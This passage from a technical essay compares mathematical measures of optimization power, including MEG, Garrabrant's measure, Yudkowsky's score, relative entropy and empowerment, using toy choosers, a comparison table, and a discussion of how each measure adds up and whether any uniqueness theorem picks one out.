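An unobtainable prize worth 100 lowers the better-of-two chooser's score in Garrabrant's order but not in MEG's. *Best arm identification in rare events* (2023) gives the condition under which the nearest distribution in Garrabrant's order puts probability on the highest allowed value even though the default never produces it. In this case, that distribution gives the prize a probability of 1.3%, which accounts for most of the increase in the average.

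Rényi's parameter α, like γ, can connect MEG to Garrabrant's gain term. Mroueh proves that D_α(P‖Q)/α tends to D(Q‖P) as α tends to zero. The minimum of D_α(p′‖p)/α therefore equals MEG at α = 1 and approaches Garrabrant's gain term as α approaches zero. Unlike most members of the Cressie–Read family, these divergences add over independent experiments. No one seems to have proposed the intermediate orders as measures of optimization, and it isn't clear what they would be useful for.

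### From the decision to the target

Wentworth's theorem about distance and MEG's theorem about pseudo-terminal goals have the same form. If a distant target T responds to a nearby variable S in the same way whatever the system does, then the score at S is at least the score at T.

Wentworth's proof carries two distributions forward from S to T, while the MEG proof carries a utility function back from T to S. The second method also proves Wentworth's theorem. Replacing f with its average given S in the Donsker–Varadhan formula for T leaves the first term, E_q[f], unchanged. The subtracted term cannot increase, because the exponential function is convex and so the average of e^f is at least e to the power of the average of f. Any score achievable at T can therefore be matched or exceeded at S.

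The same step connects the two measures directly. Let T be any target of a single decision A, made after observing O. Let D(T) be the relative entropy between the target's actual distribution and the one that uniform choices would produce. If MEG allows every utility function over the target, then

D(T) ≤ MEG_T ≤ I(O; A) + D(A‖uniform).

The left inequality holds because MEG averages out the noise between decision and target before exponentiating, so the noise does not lower MEG. This is why the unreliable courier cut the relative entropy of the chooser that always picks the best option to 0.78 bits but left its MEG at 3.

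The right-hand inequality holds because no model can predict a policy's actions better than the policy itself. The policy's advantage over a uniform guess is the mutual information between observations and actions, plus a term for how unevenly the system uses its actions overall. The lopsided mouse, which always finds cheese on the right but only 60% of the time on the left, has 0.40 bits of the first and 0.12 bits of the second. Its MEG for the cheese and the relative entropy of getting the cheese are both 0.28 bits. For the better-of-two chooser, with both draws as observations and the prize as the target, the relative entropy of the prize is 0.27 bits, while MEG and the policy's advantage over a uniform guess are both 0.875 bits.

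Mroueh shows that if the default distribution of utility has tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the gain in expected utility is at most √(2σ²D), where D is the relative entropy in nats and σ² describes the spread of the tails. For the eight prizes, σ² is the variance, so the gain is at most √(2D) standard deviations. The better-of-two chooser gains 0.57 standard deviations, where the limit is 0.61, and the chooser that always takes the best prize gains 1.53, where the limit is 2.04. Heavier tails raise the limit, because a little extra probability on rare, enormous rewards can then raise expected utility a great deal.

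### Two choosers, sixteen scores

The table shows both choosers' scores, in bits unless the row gives another unit. The always-the-best chooser sees the eight prizes in shuffled positions and picks a position.

| Measure | Better of two | Always the best | First score as a share of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's score, averaged | 1.61 | 3 | 54% |
| The same, minus the default's average | 0.52 | 1.91 | 27% |
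| Utility-weighted version | 0.87 | 2 | 44% |
| Relative entropy from the default | 0.27 | 3 | 9% |
| Relative entropy, default first | 0.38 | ∞ | – |
| Code length saved compared with a random draw, α = 1 | 1.31 | 3.5 | 37.5% |
| Altair's formula (no unit) | 0.375 | 1 | 37.5% |
| Gain in standard deviations | 0.57 | 1.53 | 37.5% |
| Garrabrant's measure | 0.25 | ∞ | – |
| MEG, with prizes as actions | 0.245 | 3 | 8% |
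| MEG, with each chooser's own options | 0.875 | 3 | 29% |
| Information in the action about the observations | 0.875 | 3 | 29% |
| Least information the result requires | 0.27 | 3 | 9% |
| Empowerment | 0.875 | 3 | 29% |
| Bi-predictability (ratio) | 0.28 | 0 | – |
| Share of own ability used (ratio) | 1 | 1 | 100% |

Kosoy's measure is missing because no program can compute it, and the log-odds of Orseau and colleagues are missing because they depend on the number of rounds and the list of candidate devices.

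The always-the-best chooser scores higher on most of the measures, but by very different margins. On Yudkowsky's average, the better-of-two chooser scores more than half as much as the always-the-best chooser, partly because even a random draw scores 1.09 bits. Yudkowsky's measure also scores each prize by how rare it is to get one at least as good, whereas relative entropy depends only on the change in each prize's own probability.

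The rows at 37.5% are all expected utility in different units. Relative entropy and MEG start much lower because they grow roughly with the square of a small gain, so a chooser with 37.5% of the largest possible gain has much less than 37.5% of the largest possible relative entropy.

MEG's two rows differ because only the second adjusts for the better-of-two chooser's limited options. The share of own ability also adjusts for them and ranks the choosers equal.

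The values in the information rows don't depend on how much each outcome is worth, so a chooser who keeps the worse draw would get the same numbers. The least information the result requires equals the relative entropy here because the default distribution is uniform and choosing blindly leaves that distribution unchanged. Bi-predictability is zero for the chooser who always picks the best option because the result never varies, so there is nothing to predict.

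Many of the entries equal 3 because there is only one best prize. If quality instead varied continuously and someone always got a random result from the top eighth, the relative entropy would still be 3 bits. The average of Yudkowsky's measure would be 4.44 bits, because results within the top eighth differ in rank.

### An entropy built on Yudkowsky's score

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel made the most direct attempt to turn the measures into a family, in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*. The proposal puts Yudkowsky's score in place of the surprisal in Shannon's entropy, and defines counterparts of cross-entropy, relative entropy and mutual information by analogy. The new entropy is

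H(p) = Σ p(x) OP_p(x).

On this scheme, an action's average Yudkowsky score is a cross-entropy. But for a continuous default without ties, the entropy is always 1 nat, because it is the mean of an exponential distribution with rate 1. It doesn't depend on the width of the distribution or on the ordering. Subtracting it therefore only lowers the average score by 1 nat, which gives the corrected score in the best-of-n table.

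For discrete outcomes the entropy does vary, but differently from Shannon entropy. If a good outcome has probability 0.1 and a bad one 0.9, the entropy is 0.33 bits. If the probabilities are swapped, it is 0.14 bits, whereas Shannon entropy would stay the same. The entropy also violates Shannon's grouping rule. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 0.5 bits, so under that rule four equally likely outcomes, reached by two successive even choices, should have 1 bit, but they have 0.85.

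The proposed mutual information compares the chance of doing at least as well on two variables together with the product of the separate chances. It is zero for independent variables, as it should be. If two coins always match, it is 0.5 bits, which is the entropy of one coin under this scheme. But if they always differ, it is zero, even though each coin determines the other. For two continuous variables that move in exactly opposite directions, it is minus infinity. Gietelink Oldenziel offered the scheme as a quick comment, and it may be fixable, but the theorems that make the standard quantities useful don't hold for the scheme's versions of them.

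### Uniqueness and adding up

No one has proved a uniqueness theorem that selects an interesting measure of optimization. The closest result for measures that ignore preferences is Mu, Pomatto and colleagues' theorem about combinations of Rényi divergences. Wentworth's relative entropy meets the theorem's conditions, but so do infinitely many other measures, and none of them distinguishes keeping the better draw from keeping the worse one. For measures that use utilities, the six requirements lead back to expected utility. Ortega and Braun's theorem singles out a formula, but that formula converts probabilities into rewards and does not measure how well anyone did.

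Replacing convex-linearity with additivity does not single out one measure. Signed MEG meets the two invariance requirements, the zero requirement and strict monotonicity. It is also additive, in that it doubles for someone who does equally well in two identical boxes and cares about total worth. Half the squared gain in standard deviations, with the same sign rule, meets all of these requirements too. Signed MEG gives 0.245 bits for the better-of-two chooser and 3 bits for always taking the best prize, while the other measure gives 0.237 and 1.68 bits.

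No single parameter connects all the measures. γ and α connect Garrabrant's gain term with MEG, and γ also connects them to the squared standard deviations, but only for gains on a single decision without observations. Neither parameter covers Yudkowsky's average or the information measures.

The measures also differ in how they score two independent achievements together. Keeping the better of two draws from each of two boxes, rather than from just one box, doubles the relative entropy to 0.54 bits. The gain in standard deviations rises only from 0.57 to 0.81, and the share of the largest possible gain stays at 37.5%. Yudkowsky's scores for separate boxes generally don't add if a high draw from one box can make up for a low draw from another.

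Uneven skill makes the problem worse. Suppose someone always takes the best prize from one box and draws at random from another. The two choices have separate MEG scores of 3 and 0 bits. Their joint score, based on total worth, is 0.90 bits, the same as for someone who averages 5.25 from each box, because known-utility MEG depends only on the average total. In general, the joint score is at most the sum of the separate scores, and equals that sum when the same β fits both tasks.

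Altair's differences in Yudkowsky's score always add up over successive steps because the intermediate scores cancel, but relative entropies usually don't add up this way. For example, the relative entropy is 0.27 bits for moving from a random draw to the better of two draws, and 2.09 bits for moving from there to always taking the best option. These sum to 2.36 bits, whereas moving directly from a random draw to always taking the best option gives 3 bits.
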